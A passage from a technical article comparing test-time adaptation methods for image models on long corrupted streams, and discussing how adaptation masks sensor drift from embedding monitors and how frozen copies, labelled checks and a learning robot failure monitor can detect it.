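Tent ended up far below the unadapted model, although the Tent paper argued that its objective needed no safeguard against adapting too much. Using only the current batch's statistics was safe in these tests because nothing carries over to the next batch. EATA did well overall, but with a vision transformer it fell below the unadapted model on the medium streams (38.5% against 42.0%).

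RDumb trains much as EATA does, but without the penalty, and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. Resetting loses little accuracy because the model reaches its best accuracy about 200 steps later. The exact interval also makes little difference. On a separate set of corruptions, accuracy was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with resets every 2,000. At the crossing, 1,000 steps, each using a batch of 64 frames, would take about 22 days.

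Persistent test-time adaptation, or PeTTA, tries to avoid collapse without discarding what the model has learned. Hoang and colleagues measure how far each class's average embedding has moved from its original position. If $d^2$ is the squared distance relative to the original spread, the warning signal is

$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-d^2}$$

PeTTA multiplies the teacher's update rate by $1-\gamma$ and strengthens the pull towards the original weights in proportion to $\gamma$. The update rate falls to 61% of its starting value when $d^2 = 0.5$ and to 5% when $d^2 = 3$. PeTTA also penalises predictions that differ from the original model's. However, sensor drift can produce the same signal as encoder drift. A camera that suddenly became noisier could also move the averages, which would slow adaptation just when it was needed.

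Each method went through the same 15 corruptions of ImageNet 20 times, with similar images arriving together, as they would from a camera.

| Method | Accuracy, first pass | Accuracy, twentieth pass |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| RoTTA (teacher and student) | 31.7% | 0.4% |
| TRIBE (teacher, student and original model) | 36.4% | 0.1% |
| RDumb | 27.8% | 26.9% |
| ROID (keeps blending in the original weights) | 37.3% | 37.5% |
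| PeTTA | 34.7% | 39.8% |

TRIBE performed best of these methods on CIFAR-10-C over 20 passes, so good early results are weak evidence of how long a method will keep working.

### Newer resets and a teacher that stays frozen

Retests have not confirmed PeTTA's lead over RDumb. On the streams from Press and colleagues, Hoang's team reported an accuracy of about 36% for PeTTA and 25% for RDumb. In September 2026, Sójka and colleagues reported 13.4% for PeTTA, below the 16.8% of the unadapted model, and 37.0% for RDumb. Different settings may explain part of the discrepancy. Hoang's paper describes RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images, while the original resets after every 1,000 batches of 64 images.

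A fixed timetable can still reset the model too early or too late, and accuracy drops after each full reset. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset only when predictions concentrate on fewer classes than they did recently. They restore the layers nearest the output first, since label errors corrupt those layers earliest, and restore more layers when the concentration is stronger. Their measure of concentration had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. On the hardest streams they report a 44% improvement over the previous best method, presumably a relative figure, since accuracies there were around 10%. At the crossing, a quiet night would also concentrate the predictions on one answer and could trigger a needless reset.

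Sójka's team tried a simpler remedy. They kept the teacher frozen ($\beta = 1$) and used the student's predictions. The student can still improve because it learns to make consistent predictions for differently altered versions of an image. Across four methods, five long streams and two batch sizes, the usual moving teacher left the model at least 1% worse than no adaptation in 21 of 40 cases. With a frozen teacher, the model collapsed in three of the 40.

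Making a self-updating model more stable can reduce its accuracy. Freezing the teacher in one method, CoTTA, lowered accuracy over 20 passes through ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 35.4%. A teacher that updated very slowly also beat the frozen one over 20 passes, but had fallen well below it by 100. A method's ranking therefore depends on the length of the test, and nobody knows how many passes correspond to ten years at a crossing. Three years after its publication, RDumb still had the highest average accuracy across the five streams with batches of 64. All the corruption in these streams was artificial.

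### What adaptation hides from a monitor

Adaptation can remove the signal that an embedding monitor is meant to detect. Suppose ageing raises the mean input to a normalisation layer by $s$ per batch. With the update from the start of this section, the stored mean lags the input mean by a constant $9s$. If the input mean takes five years to move from 0 to 1, at 45 batches a day, this lag is about 0.0001. The outputs of the later layers, including the final embeddings, would barely change. The drift would instead appear in the stored mean, which would have risen to almost 1. Logging the stored statistics takes few resources and keeps the drift visible.

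Normalisation can restore the range of the values without restoring the lost detail. If a signal has a variance of 1 and noise adds another 1, the normalisation layer divides by $\sqrt{2}$ and the variance returns to 1. The mean and variance look normal, even though half of the variance is now noise.

Old reference embeddings also stop matching the updated encoder. The table again uses the two-number embeddings with a reference centre of (4, 2). In this hypothetical example, the sensor's ageing moves the centre by 1, and adaptation cancels 0.9 of that shift.

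| Encoder | Frames from installation day | Today's frames |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Adapted | (3.1, 2) | (4.1, 2) |

A monitor that compares the stored reference with the live embeddings measures a shift of only 0.1, from (4, 2) to (4.1, 2). If a technician then installs a new sensor, the frames return to their original state, but the encoder is still adapted to the old sensor. The pedestrian's embedding, which used to be at (5, 2), is now at (4.1, 2). Its first coordinate is below the head's threshold of 4.6, so the model misses the pedestrian until it adapts back.

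Any other program that uses the embeddings has the same problem, and its confidence may stay high when it is wrong. When Sahoo and colleagues applied simulated updates to text embeddings, a fixed classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its mistakes.

### Frozen copies, fixed images and labelled checks

The table also shows how to separate the two kinds of drift. Running a frozen copy of the encoder on the live frames gives the top row, where any shift comes from the sensor or the street. The copy does not need to process every frame. If the model runs at 25 frames a second and the copy encodes one frame every 30 seconds, the copy adds about 0.13% to the computation.

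After each update, the operator can measure encoder drift by re-encoding the frames saved on installation day. For a model that adapts, the saved set should also include recent noisy frames, because a model that has adapted to noise may do worse on clean images without doing worse on the noisy images it now receives. The operator can also log how often the frozen and adapted models' predictions differ, which Lim and colleagues already compute to control their adaptation. A full reset makes the old reference window valid again, although the next update starts to undo this.

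*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed set of labelled images to estimate the adapted model's errors on unlabelled ones. After each update, the model rescores the same 1,000 labelled images, and the monitor chooses the uncertainty threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. A threshold chosen only once would go out of date, because Tent lowers the model's uncertainty whether or not its answers improve. If 30% of live frames exceed the new threshold, and 4% of the labelled images exceeded the original threshold despite being answered correctly, the live error rate is at least about 26%. The monitor tracks this lower bound with a confidence sequence and raises an alarm when the bound exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

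When the researchers gradually increased Gaussian noise on ImageNet photographs, the monitor raised the alarm only slightly later than one that used the true labels. Tent delayed the point at which errors became too frequent but did not prevent it. The monitor also detected a collapse in which the model gave every image the same answer, which the researchers provoked with an extreme learning rate.

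The bound assumes that the uncertainty scores still separate right from wrong answers well enough on the new inputs, which only new labels can confirm. Because the average covers the whole deployment, old data also delay the alarm. If the error rate jumps to 50% after a year at 10%, the average takes about 52 days to pass 15%, even without a margin for chance. An operator would need to restart the average regularly.

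### A robot failure monitor that learns from outcomes

A monitor can also keep learning while the model it monitors stays fixed. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on robot arms whose models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the current attempt will fail. After each attempt, it refits only its last, linear layer on the actual outcome, with a penalty for moving away from the original layer. Unlike test-time adaptation, this method has a true label for every update.

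The researchers compared the self-updating monitor with a frozen version in simulations that changed the light, the objects, the camera position or the robot's wear without notice. They scored both by AUROC, which here measures how well a monitor's peak warnings separate failed from successful attempts at the same task.

| Simulated tasks | Frozen monitor | Learning monitor | Gain under wear alone |
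|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks | 0.707 | 0.736 | +0.030 |
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.748 | +0.046 |
| Spatial tasks, other kinds of change | 0.781 | 0.802 | Not tested |
| Spatial tasks, new random seeds | 0.719 | 0.752 | −0.011 |
| Spatial tasks, different robot model | 0.663 | 0.656 | −0.012 |

Learning helped when wear made the fingers slippery (the first two rows) but not when it weakened movements (the last two). The gain was 0.032 on the third set of tasks, which included sensor noise. The results for single kinds of change have no error margins, and each change was a sudden switch to a new fixed setting, so these results are weak evidence about slow ageing.

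A monitor that retrained itself whenever an MMD test detected drift did worse than the frozen monitor on all five sets. On the tasks used to design the learning monitor, the test typically detected drift 17 attempts late. Resetting a monitor also discards useful experience along with the outdated experience.

The largest gains came from 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, in which the task or the version of the robot's model changed without warning. After the change, the frozen monitor scored 0.536 and the learning monitor scored 0.656. The frozen monitor's inputs were now activations from a network it had not been fitted to, a problem much like that of a reference window after an encoder update. But before any change, the learning monitor did worse, scoring 0.56 against 0.62. In simulation, the learning monitor's false alarm rate stayed between 8% and 9%, near the 10% target, but rose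 to between 19% and 37% when the light and the objects changed together.

A model that updates itself in the field by learning from the outcomes of its attempts needs a way to find out what those outcomes were. A robot can often check whether a cup reached the shelf, but nobody records the pedestrians a camera misses at a crossing.
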